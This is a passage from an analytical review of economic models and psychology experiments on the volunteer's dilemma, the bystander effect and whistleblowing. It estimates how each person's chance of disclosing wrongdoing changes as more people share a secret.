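*Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) distinguishes games in which players observe one another from games in which they do not. When players can observe one another, each must decide how long to wait in the hope that somebody else will act. In a simple version, each knower loses d for every year the wrongdoing continues. Waiting is worthwhile only if the others are likely enough to speak in the meantime, which means that their combined yearly rate of disclosure must equal d/c. Each person's rate is therefore d/c divided by N − 1, and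 the exponent again approaches 1 for large groups. If d is half of c, two knowers have a 63% chance of exposing the wrongdoing within a year, and a very large group has a 39% chance. The secret always comes out eventually, which the one-off game does not imply. However, this kind of waiting requires knowers to see one another's disclosures, and an official cannot see whether a colleague has already written to the inspector general.

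Hagen's objection that one leak is often not enough also applies here. Suppose a newspaper will publish only if two people confirm the story, and that anyone who talks to it suffers the same harm whether or not it publishes. A lone knower stays silent, since talking achieves nothing. Two knowers may both talk, each relying on the other, or both stay silent. If the harm is half as large as the benefit of publication, each of three knowers may talk with a probability of 50%, but with four or more, nobody talks unless they can agree on which two will. With four, each person's confirmation matters only if exactly one of the other three talks, and the chance of that is at most 44%, too low to justify talking. The rate per person therefore rises from zero and then falls sharply, so no single exponent describes it.

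Not everyone prefers to leave the job to others. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) put people in groups of two to eight and gave everyone but one a $10 bonus. Anyone with a bonus could offer to give up a small sum so that the person without one would receive the rest of a bonus, but only the first to volunteer paid. Bergstrom and colleagues reasoned that only people who wanted to be the one to help would volunteer immediately. When helping cost $1, 22% volunteered immediately if donors were anonymous and 36% if the organizers promised to name the donor publicly. When it cost $4, the figures were 15% and 19%.

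People of this kind act at the same rate however many others could act, so they set a minimum for the per-person rate. They were less common when helping cost more, and the consequences of revealing a secret are much worse than losing $4. Even a very low minimum matters in a large group, though. If each of a thousand knowers has a 0.1% chance of disclosing in a year regardless of what the others do, the chance of exposure that year is at least 63%.

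### When most knowers would never speak

The assumption that fits secrets worst is that every knower thinks disclosure is worth the burden of making it. Many people who know of wrongdoing would stay silent even if they were the only ones who knew. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) adds such people to the game. A share γ of the population is moral, meaning only that the outcome matters more to them than the burden of acting. The rest are selfish and never act. Each person knows γ and their own type but not anyone else's.

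A lone person drawn at random therefore acts with probability γ. In a group, each moral person acts with probability

σ = (1/γ) × (1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))),

or with certainty if this comes to more than 1. Setting γ to 1 gives Diekmann's result. Multiplying σ by γ gives the per-person rate, which is simply γ or Diekmann's rate, whichever is smaller.

Suppose 1% of people are moral and the cost is half the benefit. The table shows what happens as the group grows.

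| Knowers | Chance that a given one discloses | Chance that anyone does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 69 | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.70% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 50% |

In groups of up to 69 knowers, every moral person speaks and the exponent is 0, as Grimes assumed. In larger groups, the exponent is about 1. A researcher who compared a lone knower with a group of a thousand would calculate an exponent of 0.39, which is wrong for both small and large groups.

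Campos-Mercade derives from this a rule for when a group is less likely to act than one person. Once moral people are common enough to free ride, the group's chance of acting no longer depends on how many of them there are, and stays at the level in Diekmann's model, 1 − (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). A lone person is more likely to act than the group only if γ is higher than that. If the cost is half the benefit, γ must exceed 75% for a group of two, 58% for a group of five and about 50% for a very large group. He applies the rule to whistleblowing and concludes that a group of witnesses is more likely to report than a single witness when few workers would accept the risk of retaliation.

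This should cover most secrets, but only if the few willing people are strongly willing. If they value disclosure only slightly more than its cost, even a small chance that somebody else will speak keeps them quiet. If 1% of people are moral and the cost of disclosure is 99% of its benefit, free riding begins with the third knower. The total chance of disclosure peaks at about 2% with two knowers and falls back towards 1% as the group grows.

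Campos-Mercade tested the model on 378 people at the University of Hamburg. Each had €10 and could pay €3 to make sure a recipient with nothing got €5. One payment was enough, and one, two or three people could make it. Across all rounds, 56% paid when alone, 43% in pairs and 36% in groups of three, which gives an exponent of about 0.4.

He then sorted people by whether they had paid when alone, and told them how many members of their new pool of six had done so. Those who had paid when alone behaved very differently depending on that number.

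| Members of the pool who had paid alone | Paid when alone | Paid as one of two | Paid as one of three | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 of 6 | 85% | 52% | 40% | 0.7 |
| About 1.5 of 6 | 85% | 69% | 60% | 0.3 |

Generous people held back more when they expected others to be generous, as the model predicts. But the model also implies that people in the second row should hardly have held back, since they had almost nobody to rely on. Campos-Mercade accepts that strategy does not fully explain the results and that people in groups may also care less about the outcome. An official may therefore feel less responsible among colleagues than she would alone, even when she expects none of them to talk.

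The rule about groups held up better. Participants said what they would do in each possible pool of six people. When the potential donors came from a pool with one moral member, a recipient was 19 percentage points more likely to get the money from a group of two than from one person, and 29 points more likely from a group of three. When all six were moral, the recipient was 18 points less likely to get it from a group of two and 9 points less likely from a group of three. The effect of groups changed from positive to negative at about five moral members in six.

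Campos-Mercade also reanalyzed the bystander experiments that Fischer and colleagues had pooled. In 48 of the 80 experiments that allowed the comparison, a group was more likely to help than a lone person. Groups tended to do worse only where lone bystanders helped more than about 80% of the time. He warns that some such pattern would appear by chance, because an experiment that happens to overestimate how often lone people help also makes groups look worse by comparison. The laboratory result does not have this problem, but all of its groups were very small.

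### Sharing the cost of speaking

In all the games so far, a person who speaks bears the same cost however many others speak. Real whistleblowers might expect retaliation to weaken as more of them come forward, because twenty people are harder to dismiss than one. Weesie and Franzen's *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* splits a fixed cost equally among everyone who volunteers. Amir, Machowska and Tian's *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) makes each volunteer's cost fall faster. If the benefit is 1 and a lone volunteer's cost is c, each of k volunteers bears a cost of c^k. With c at 0.5, the cost is 0.5 for one volunteer, 0.25 each for two and 0.125 each for three.

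This makes each knower more likely to speak at a given group size. When c is 0.5, each of 20 knowers speaks with a probability of 6.9%, compared with 3.6% in Diekmann's game, and the chance that at least one speaks is 76% instead of 52%. But the per-person rate still falls as the group grows, and in large groups the exponent is again close to 1.

Amir and colleagues prove that the total can still rise with group size if c is low enough, and they suggest that this may make wrongdoing more likely to come out in larger organizations. The proof is correct but matters little in practice for secrets. Their formula implies that a very large group does better than a pair only if c is below about 0.27, and at such low values of c a pair would already expose the wrongdoing more than 99% of the time.

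The model assumes that a lone knower would find speaking worthwhile. If she would not, sharing the harm cannot persuade her as long as one disclosure is enough. Suppose speaking alone would do her twice as much harm as good. If enough others spoke with her, her share of the harm would be smaller than the benefit, but she would get the same benefit without any harm by letting them speak. If nobody else spoke, she would bear all the harm herself. She does best by staying silent in either case. The same is true of everyone else, so nobody speaks at any group size.

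A group of lawyers recently launched Psst, a nonprofit that brings whistleblowers together to spread the burden of disclosure. Amir and colleagues expect this contact to give members moral support and make retaliation less practical. Psst cannot force anyone to come forward, so each member still has a reason to let the others go first. It is likely to help most when several accounts are worth more than one, or when people value taking part for its own sake.

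### Speaking only if others do

Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, studies people who want to speak out but fear being one of only a few who do. He proposes a contract in which people sign a statement privately. An administrator publishes all the names together once enough people have signed, and otherwise publishes none. For example, a letter from university staff might become public only when 200 of them have signed it. Cashman applies the idea to public letters and collective whistleblowing.

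In Cashman's model, everyone who joins gains something from having their name on the statement and also loses something, but the loss shrinks as the published group grows. The contract removes the risk of being one of only a few names published. But signing takes some effort, which is wasted if the contract never reaches its threshold. In Cashman's worked example the net gain is small. On his index of how favourable conditions are, people begin to join at 0.618 under the contract and at 0.643 when they have to speak openly.

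The result also depends on a vanguard, people who would take part whatever the others did. In favourable conditions, there must be enough of them to reach the threshold alone. This assumption may be reasonable for a controversial letter at a university, but it is less plausible for people who share a classified secret. They also have to trust the administrator, since an employer could set up a false contract to collect the names of potential leakers.

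Cashman does not calculate how the per-person rate changes with N, but a simple example illustrates it. Suppose each knower has a 10% chance of signing and the administrator publishes the statement once five knowers have signed. With four knowers, the contract can never succeed. With ten, it succeeds 0.16% of the time, and a given knower's chance of signing and seeing the statement published is 0.08%. With a hundred, it succeeds 98% of the time, and a given knower's chance rises to 9.9%. Between ten and a hundred knowers the exponent is about −2, so each person is far more likely to disclose in the larger group.

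Whether disclosure becomes more or less likely as more people know depends on what makes a group safe. If five people are safe because an employer cannot easily dismiss five people at once, larger groups are more likely to disclose. But safety might depend on the signers' share of the staff, which is how Cashman measures the size of a coalition. If the contract needs 20% of the knowers to sign, it succeeds 26% of the time with ten knowers and 0.2% of the time with a hundred, because the share who sign in the larger group is almost always close to the average of 10%. Nobody seems to have established whether retaliation depends more on the number of people who speak or on their share.

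### Being believed

More witnesses could also encourage disclosure by making an accusation more credible. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a boss who has several opportunities to break the rules, each in front of a different employee. The employees decide at the same time whether to accuse him, and those who do are more likely to suffer retaliation if the accusation fails. A judge then convicts if it seems likely enough that the boss committed at least one offence.

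In Pei and Strulovici's model, when the punishment is severe, the judge convicts only if every employee accuses. The boss responds by committing at most one offence, so an employee who sees it knows that the others probably saw nothing and may not back her up. Pei and Strulovici prove that each employee is nonetheless more likely to accuse as the number of employees grows, so the exponent is negative. They contrast this result with models in which people free ride.

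In larger groups, the extra accusations come from employees who saw no offence, so the judge learns less from the accusations and the boss offends more often. Pei and Strulovici argue for judging each charge separately, which in their model makes accusations informative and offences rare. Their model also differs from a shared secret, because each employee sees a different act. The employees therefore cannot confirm one another's accounts in the way that officials who have all read the same memo can.

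A lone witness can sometimes get protection from the person who receives the report instead of from colleagues. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a single potential whistleblower whom the wrongdoer can threaten. If an investigator acts whenever the whistleblower reports and never otherwise, the wrongdoer can tell from the investigator's behaviour that she spoke, and punish her. An investigator who also makes some unprompted inspections gives her the kind of cover a leaker gets from having many colleagues. The model has only one witness, so it makes no prediction about the exponent, but it shows that one reason for p to rise with numbers depends on how the person who receives the report behaves.

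The listener may also refuse to act at all. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models reports to managers in the British National Health Service. A whistleblower gains B if managers accept the report, suffers a punishment P if they reject it, and pays a cost c either way. She reports only if her chance of being accepted is higher than

(P + c) / (B + P).

With B at 10, P at 6 and c at 2, she needs a 50% chance that managers will accept her report. Abolishing the punishment would lower this to 20%. If managers are certain to reject the report, she stays silent however small c is. The condition doesn't depend on how many people know, so in that case p(N) is zero at every N and there is no exponent to estimate.

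In Ercole's model, having more knowers often does not make managers more likely to listen, because colleagues who support a report have to give evidence, which invites questions about their own conduct. When a problem involves a whole department, nearly everyone who could confirm it has conduct of their own to explain. Staff who privately believe the whistleblower therefore stay silent, and managers take their silence as a sign that the report is weak. Some colleagues may even file complaints against her.

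Ercole cites the Countess of Chester Hospital, where consultants raised the alarm about deaths among newborn babies. Although the consultants were senior doctors and spoke as a group, executives did not listen to them. The executives sent them into mediation with the nurse they had reported and made them apologize to her in writing.

He concludes that protecting whistleblowers from punishment may lead to more reports without more being accepted, and he proposes an amnesty for colleagues who give evidence. His model covers only internal reports, but an employee whose managers will never listen may still go to a regulator or a journalist, whose willingness to act does not depend on what the managers want.

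## Experiments on helping and volunteering in groups

Models can give a group-size exponent of 0, 1 or well below 0, depending on their assumptions. Experiments can narrow this range because researchers can give everyone the same decision and vary only the number of other people who could act instead. The experiments below involve emergencies and small sums of money, not secrets, but they count the people who did nothing, whereas Grimes could study only secrets that somebody had exposed.

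### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané wanted each student to know that others were listening, but not how they were reacting. Students at New York University sat alone in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about the pressures of college life. The experimenter promised not to listen, so that he would not be the obvious person to help. One speaker admitted that he was prone to seizures. When his next turn came, he began to stammer and choke, and asked for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so students could not ask whether somebody had already gone for help. To report the seizure, a student had to leave her room and tell an assistant in the corridor.

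The share of listeners who reported the seizure before the sounds stopped fell from 85% of lone listeners to 31% of those who believed four others were listening. The implied chance that at least one person would report it stayed near 85% for one, two and five listeners. But help would have come more slowly from the larger group. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had reported the seizure, but nobody who believed that four others were listening had done so.

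The totals for two and five listeners are hypothetical. Each student's companions were recordings, so Darley and Latané calculated what would have happened if several such students had heard the same seizure. The calculation is probably about right for real students in separate rooms, since they could hardly influence one another. It would not hold for five people in one room, because they would see one another hesitate.

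Students in the larger groups helped less often, yet they said afterwards that the other listeners had made no difference to what they did. Whistleblowers who say in interviews that they never thought about how many others knew may also be mistaken. The students who stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands, and many asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students had never decided against helping and were still torn when the experiment ended. But nobody who had waited more than three minutes went on to report the seizure.

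### Bystanders who can see one another

In 1981 Latané and Nida reviewed more than 50 experiments and concluded that a victim is generally more likely to get help from a single witness than from a group. Stalder found that they had made an arithmetic error for experiments in which bystanders knew of one another but were apart. They had divided the sum of 24 results for lone bystanders by 23, which gave an average helping rate of 84% instead of 82%. The rate for groups was 89%. With the correction, the difference is statistically significant, so separated groups were slightly more likely to help than one person.

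Stalder also averaged the results by group size. The table shows his averages for separated bystanders and for real groups whose members could see or talk to one another. It also gives the per-person rate that would produce each average if the members decided independently.

| Bystanders | Apart: someone helps | Apart: per-person rate | Together: someone helps | Together: per-person rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
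| 1 | 80% | 80% | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 87% | 64% | 51% | 30% |
| 3 | 91% | 55% | 49% | 20% |
| 5 | 93% | 41% | 58% | 16% |

Between one bystander and five, the exponent is about 0.4 for people who were apart and 0.8 for people who were together. The difference between these exponents is only a rough guide, because each average comes from a different set of experiments and those for three and five bystanders rest on only four or five results each. One would expect a higher exponent for people who are together, since they may also misread one another's calm and fear being judged. Officials who learn of a programme by reading documents at their own desks are more like the separated bystanders, while those who attend weekly meetings about it are more like the bystanders in one room.

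The pattern for separated people also appears in studies that didn't use recordings. Stalder reanalysed three studies of requests for help sent by email or over the internet, two of which used real groups. In each study, individual recipients were less likely to respond when more people had received the request, but the sender was more likely to get help from somebody.

### Danger, friends and street fights

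Fischer and colleagues estimated the average bystander effect at g = −0.35, meaning that the presence of other people lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation. If half of people helped when alone, a fall of that size would leave roughly 35% helping when others were present. The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when helping carried a physical risk.

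An experiment led by Peter Fischer and described in The Psychologist suggests that danger can greatly reduce the effect of a second bystander. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant did. When he was large and strong, the figures were 44% and 40%. The exponent from one person to two is 3.1 in the mild case and 0.1 in the dangerous one.

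One explanation is that danger leaves little doubt that somebody needs help. If so, an official who finds evidence of killings should pay less attention to her colleagues' calm than one who finds an arguable breach of privacy law. Another is that a second bystander might help restrain the attacker. In *The Positive Bystander Effect*, Fischer and Greitemeyer (2013) even found that passive bystanders made people more likely to help when they expected serious consequences for themselves. Whistleblowers also expect serious consequences, but theirs come from an employer, often months later, when it may not help much that others were present at the time.

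The effect of group size also depends on how the bystanders are related. *The Responsive Bystander* (Levine and Crowther, 2008) reports four experiments, one of which used a scene of street violence. Adding bystanders made people less likely to intervene if the bystanders were strangers and more likely if they were friends. Larger groups also encouraged helping when the bystanders and the victim belonged to the same social category, such as women, and participants were thinking of themselves in those terms. The last experiment measured real helping instead of stated intentions and found the same pattern.

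Rutkowski, Gruder and Romer (1983) reasoned that pressure to follow a group's norms may grow with its size, at least from two people to three or four, so a close-knit group that believes in helping should help more as it grows. Stalder mentions an experiment with members of social-service groups in which a separated group was 43 percentage points more likely to help than a lone person, the largest such advantage in the review.

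The bystanders in these experiments either had ties to the victim or belonged to groups that valued helping. Agency staff who share a secret may behave differently, because they have ties to the wrongdoer and may enforce loyalty instead. If so, the same reasoning implies that members of a close-knit department would become less willing to disclose wrongdoing as the department grew.

Staged emergencies rarely involve more than a handful of people. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 real street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster for *Would I be Helped?*. On average, 16 bystanders were present and about four of them tried to calm things down, for example by holding an aggressor back. At least one bystander intervened in this way in 91% of the conflicts, and each extra bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.1.

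Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person became less likely to act as the crowd grew, but their figures give some indication that this happened. Overall, about 23% of bystanders intervened. If each bystander had a fixed 23% chance of intervening and decided independently, every additional bystander would have multiplied the odds that someone intervened by at least 1.3. The observed odds rose more slowly, as they would if the per-person rate fell. Differences between conflicts could also explain the slower rise, since some quarrels alarm nobody, however many people are watching.

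### Games with money

In economists' versions of these experiments, everyone knows how much helping costs and whether help is needed. Participants therefore can't misread the situation and have little reason to fear looking foolish, so the main remaining reason not to help is the temptation to let somebody else pay.

In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) assigned 80 people in Copenhagen the role of victim or bystander. A victim started each round with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait for someone else to stop it.

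In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) asked 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia to decide once whether to volunteer. If at least one member of a group volunteered, everyone in the group received €10. Each volunteer paid €5 in some groups and €8 in others.

Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired 2,142 people through an online labour market to rate comments for hate speech. Afterwards, the workers could volunteer to rate another 30 comments. If at least one person in a team volunteered, everyone in the team earned a bonus of €0.90. A lone worker earned the bonus only by doing the extra work.

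*Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) reports the experiment that most closely resembles a case of wrongdoing. It involved 252 students in Zurich. In each group, one student could steal 50 points from each of two or five others, and any victim could pay 25 points to get everyone's points back.

| Experiment | Group sizes | Per-person rate | Chance that anyone acts |
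|---|---|---|---|
| Campos-Mercade | 1, 2, 4 | 75%, 71%, 65% | 75%, 93%, 98% |
| Kopányi-Peuker, cost €5 | 3, 15, 39, 103 | 31%, 20%, 23%, 21% | 67%, then 100% |
| Kopányi-Peuker, cost €8 | 3, 15, 39, 92 | 20%, 11%, 23%, 18% | 41%, then 100% |
| Hillenbrand and colleagues | 1, 3, 30, 300 | 68%, then 51–55% | 68%, 89%, then almost 100% |
| Przepiorka and Diekmann | 2, 5 | 47%, 24% | 72%, 75% |

The last column shows observed frequencies for Campos-Mercade and Kopányi-Peuker. For the other two experiments, it is calculated from the per-person rates, assuming independent decisions. Przepiorka and Diekmann also compared actual groups and found no significant difference between those with two victims and those with five. Kopányi-Peuker had only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the results in those cells are less certain than they look.

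The exponent from the smallest group to the largest is 0.73 for the theft experiment and about 0.1 or less for the others. Practice may explain part of the difference. The students in Zurich played 15 rounds before any change in the rules, which gave them time to learn that somebody else would often pay. Kopányi-Peuker mentions an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Smith in which people played 20 times in groups of two to twelve, and the individual rate also fell steadily as groups grew. Her own participants decided once and showed no steady fall. Most people who discover a serious crime at work also have no practice in deciding whether to report one.

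In large groups, people volunteered far more than the volunteer's dilemma predicts. With a cost of €5 and a group of 103, the equilibrium rate is 0.7%, but 21% volunteered. Some of them must have had motives other than the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome. Hillenbrand and colleagues measured one such motive by asking a separate set of lone workers to rate another 30 comments for no pay, and 27% did. Like Bergstrom and colleagues' immediate volunteers, such people keep the per-person rate above some minimum, however large the group.

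The volunteering rate among the online workers fell from 68% for a lone worker to 51% in teams of three and did not fall further, even in teams of 300. Of these workers, 93% recalled their team's size correctly, so inattention to it does not explain the lack of a further fall. A repeat experiment with 2,733 workers again found no effect of team size. The fall from one worker to three is harder to interpret, because a lone worker who declined was certain to lose the bonus.

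Hillenbrand and colleagues think that team size made no difference because the work had a purpose. They tested this with another 338 people. Among those told that nobody would use the extra ratings, volunteering fell significantly, from 72% in teams of three to 55% in teams of 30. Among those told that a study would use them, it fell from 73% to 64%, which was not significant. With roughly 85 people in each condition, the 8-point difference between these falls could easily be chance. This is weak evidence for the idea, though the idea is attractive as an account of disclosure because people who expose wrongdoing usually care about more than a bonus.

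A stronger result is that for each 10-percentage-point increase in a worker's estimate that somebody else would volunteer, she was about 5 points more likely to volunteer herself. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, somebody who is sure that a colleague will act should do nothing. People may follow what they take to be the norm, or they may assume that others are like themselves. If they follow the norm, an official who believes that none of her colleagues would talk becomes less likely to talk, even though exposure then depends on her.

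Group size still mattered in at least one newer experiment. PsyPost's *Gratitude makes people more helpful but it doesn't overcome the bystander effect* reports that people were less willing to give away points in larger groups. Making them feel grateful beforehand raised their willingness but did not detectably change the effect of group size.

In Campos-Mercade's experiment, 61% of lone bystanders helped at once, compared with 18% of those in pairs and 11% of those in groups of four. Most of the others still meant to help later. The exponent between one bystander and four is 1.2 for immediate help and 0.1 for help at any point in the 20 seconds. Campos-Mercade argues that people who felt less responsible would have refused to help at all, so the waiting suggests that they accepted responsibility but hoped somebody else would help first. Victims did better in larger groups because about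 30% of people never helped, and a group of four seldom consisted only of such people.

Przepiorka and Diekmann also tested groups in which one victim could recover the money for 25 points while the others had to pay 35. The victim with the lower cost acted 88% of the time in groups with two victims and 73% in groups with five, and the others hardly ever acted. In the last five rounds, the figures were 90% and 84%, a difference that could be due to chance. These groups stopped the thief more often than groups whose members all had the same cost.

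An agency would be relying on the same arrangement if its staff all left disclosure to the internal auditor. The arrangement is fragile because, if the auditor decides to keep quiet, the others may go on waiting.

### Knowing that others know

In all of these experiments, people knew that others could act. People who share a secret may not know who else knows it, and even if they do, those others may not know about them. Thomas, De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues (2016) varied such knowledge in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect*. They put participants in groups of two or five and described a fictional person who needed at least one volunteer. Some participants learned only that help was needed, while others also learned what the rest of the group knew.

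Suppose Anna and Ben have both read a memo that describes a crime. If Anna thinks she is the only reader, she has to speak or accept that the crime will continue. If she knows that Ben has also read it and thinks he is the only one, she can expect him to feel obliged to speak, so she can leave it to him. But if Ben has found out about Anna and doesn't realize that she knows about him, he will expect her to feel obliged to speak, and he will keep quiet. If Anna can work this out, she has to speak after all.

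Participants' willingness to help rose and fell as they learned more about what the others knew. The usual bystander effect appeared when everybody knew that everybody knew, a condition philosophers and economists call common knowledge. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people hold back because they work out what others will do, and not merely because responsibility feels diluted. An article in Behavioral Scientist notes that the volunteer's dilemma assumes common knowledge.

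How an institution tells its staff may therefore matter as much as how many it tells. Briefing 50 people in one room creates common knowledge, so each can reasonably leave the matter to the others. Briefing them separately creates much less of it, so each has less reason to count on the others. However, the participants were responding to a made-up request. Real officials might just guess, because reasoning about what others know becomes hard to follow after two or three steps.

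### From emergencies to secrets

A secret can last for decades, while an emergency lasts minutes. Someone who discloses a secret may also lose a career or go to prison, instead of being praised like someone who helps in an emergency.

Campos-Mercade found that people in groups mostly delay helping rather than never help. If the same is true of disclosing secrets, sharing a secret more widely should reduce the chance that a given person discloses it this year by more than it reduces the chance that she ever does. But his bystanders had a deadline and could see the loss growing by the second. An official has no deadline, and the longer she waits, the more silence she has to explain. She may behave more like the students in the seizure experiment who hesitated for three minutes and then never reported it.

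Most people helped in these experiments when they were alone, but most people who alone know a secret probably stay silent in any given year because of the threat of punishment. Free riding should therefore be weaker among people who share a secret than among students who share a bonus, although Campos-Mercade's other experiment suggests that people who share a secret could still feel that the responsibility is shared.

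Hillenbrand and colleagues suspect that the workers in their study volunteered partly to avoid looking selfish. The same concern may discourage disclosure in a loyal department, where the person who discloses looks selfish and each additional colleague is one more person to disapprove.

The experiments on emergencies also provide little evidence about large groups. If a person who alone knows a secret has a 1% chance of disclosing it in a year, extending the exponent of 0.4 for separated bystanders to a thousand knowers gives a 47% chance of exposure within the year. The exponent of 0.8 for bystanders who were together gives 4%. Both figures extrapolate from a result for five people to a group 200 times as large. Kopányi-Peuker tested groups of a hundred or more, as did Hillenbrand and colleagues, and in their experiments the per-person rate had stopped falling by a group size of 15. If the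 rate among knowers fell with an exponent of 0.8 up to 15 people and then stayed level, the chance of exposure with a thousand would be 68%.

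## Experiments on reporting wrongdoing

Unlike a bystander who fetches help for a stranger, an employee who reports wrongdoing usually has to act against a colleague or an employer. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, describe this as a conflict between loyalty to the organization and fairness to the people it harms. They also point out that a 2005 meta-analysis of what predicts whistleblowing did not address the number of bystanders, and that the question remains understudied. The experiments on it mostly compare people who alone know about the wrongdoing with people who know about it along with others. Their results conflict on whether people are less or more willing to report when others also know.

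### One insider or two

Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, studied disclosure with a game. One player, the proposer, divides a pot of money among the others, who can reject the offer. Only the proposer and one or two of the other players, the insiders, know the size of the pot. The remaining players, the outsiders, can't tell whether an offer is fair, but an insider can pay to reveal the pot's size.

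Suppose the proposer offers an outsider €5. That may be a fair share of a small pot but a very mean share of a large one. If the pot is small, an outsider who suspects it is large may reject a fair offer. The rejection would cost the insider money too, so she has a selfish reason to reveal the pot's size. If the pot is large, the proposer can pass off a mean offer as a fair one. An insider gains nothing by exposing him, so she would do it only out of altruism towards the outsiders.

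When only one insider could reveal the size of the pot, close to 60% did so, whether the pot was small or large. When a second insider could also reveal it, the result depended on the motive. The table shows the approximate rates and the chance that anyone reveals the size, assuming the two insiders decide independently.

| Reason to reveal | One insider | Each of two insiders | Either of the two | Exponent |
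|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain (small pot) | 60% | 60% | 84% | 0 |
| Altruism only (large pot) | 60% | 20% | 1 − 0.8² = 36% | 1.6 |

When altruism was their only motive, two insiders were much less likely to expose the proposer than one insider was. In the seizure experiment, going from one person to two gave an exponent of 0.46 and left the total almost unchanged. The result for large pots fits Campos-Mercade's proposed rule that one person does better than a group when most people would act if they were alone.

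The fall came entirely from people who stopped revealing anything. Those who still revealed the size behaved like lone insiders. It was as if two-thirds of the willing insiders left disclosure to the other person and the remaining third ignored him. This looks more like a population of different types, some of whom would disclose whoever else could, than like the mixed equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone becomes somewhat less likely to act.

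*Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility* (Grimm, Choo and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that purely altruistic disclosure is fragile. Insiders who expected to gain from disclosure did not leave it to the other insider, even though they would have gained more by letting the other pay for it. Grimm and colleagues therefore advised policymakers to make sure potential whistleblowers see a gain for their own group, and thought free riding among insiders would then need no further attention.

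The experiment doesn't fully support that advice. When the pot is small, the proposer has done nothing wrong. An insider who reveals its size clears his name and protects her own payment, so she doesn't face a whistleblower's conflict between loyalty and fairness. The game shows that people don't leave a profitable announcement to others, but they might still do so if the announcement were an accusation.

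The size of the stakes could also explain the result, without any special role for altruism. In Campos-Mercade's model, if 60% of people are willing to act, neither of two people free rides as long as acting costs less than 40% of the benefit it brings them. The model reproduces both rows of the table if the cost was below 40% of the benefit for small pots and about 80% for large ones. In that case, free riding would return as the number of insiders grew, even where the benefit of disclosure exceeded its cost. If the cost were a tenth of the benefit, for example, free riding would begin with the fourth insider. A game with only one or two insiders can't show which explanation is right.

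The difference matters for how governments encourage disclosure. An official who reveals that her agency is copying phone records usually gains nothing for herself, whereas an accountant who reports a fraud may qualify for a reward. American laws on financial fraud, including the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, offer whistleblowers protection and incentives. If motive is the deciding factor, a reward would make each accountant more likely to report and stop her from leaving it to her colleagues. If the stakes are the deciding factor, the reward would have to be larger where more people know.

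### From two insiders to a hundred

The exponent of 1.6 may not hold for a large agency, because the step from one insider to two is unlike any later step. A lone insider knows that the outsiders will never learn the truth unless she reveals it. Once there is a second insider, she can no longer be sure of that. Each further insider only makes it somewhat more likely that somebody else will act.

Reporting rates of 60% for a lone insider and 20% for each of two are consistent with very different patterns in larger groups. The table shows three of them.

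| What happens beyond two insiders | Someone reveals: 2 insiders | 10 insiders | 100 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exponent stays at 1.6 | 36% | 15% | 4% |
| People free ride as in Campos-Mercade's model | 36% | 22% | 20% |
| Each person's rate stays at 20% | 36% | 89% | almost 100% |

An experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues makes the last row more plausible. Their online workers volunteered less in teams of three than alone, but no less in teams of 300 than in teams of three. If the 20% who revealed the size of a large pot would have done so however many people shared the secret, the rate would not fall further in larger groups either. But an experiment with only two insiders can't show how many of the 20% were like that.

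The starting rate is also far too high for most secrets. If a lone knower has only a 1% chance of disclosing in a year, a second knower would usually make no difference in Campos-Mercade's model. If people feel less responsible whenever somebody else could act, each person's chance of disclosing might still fall by two-thirds, and the chance that either of them discloses would drop from 1% to 0.67%. Campos-Mercade's experiment found that people did hold back somewhat for this second reason, but the fall was less than two-thirds.

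### How strong the evidence is

In *Reporting Fraud*, Brink, Eller and Gan (2015) examined whether managers would report a fraudulent act, varying the strength of the evidence and whether other employees knew. When the evidence was strong, managers were more likely to report the act if they alone knew about it than if others also knew. When the evidence was weak, Brink and colleagues found no bystander effect.

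The experiment also measured how responsible the managers felt for reporting. Managers who were not alone in knowing felt less responsible, and those who felt less responsible were less likely to report. The statistical analysis attributes the effect to this feeling. This supports diffusion of responsibility as the cause, but not conclusively, because the experiment changed what managers knew and only measured how they felt. A manager who has decided not to report may understate his responsibility to justify the decision.

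Brink and colleagues' experiment may have left out one of the main ways in which coworkers discourage reporting when evidence is weak. People who are unsure whether anything is wrong look to others for a sign, as they did in the room that filled with smoke. The managers in the experiment could learn that coworkers knew about the fraud, but they probably had no chance to watch them carry on working calmly. That may be why sharing the knowledge did not have the larger effect one might have expected when the evidence was weak.

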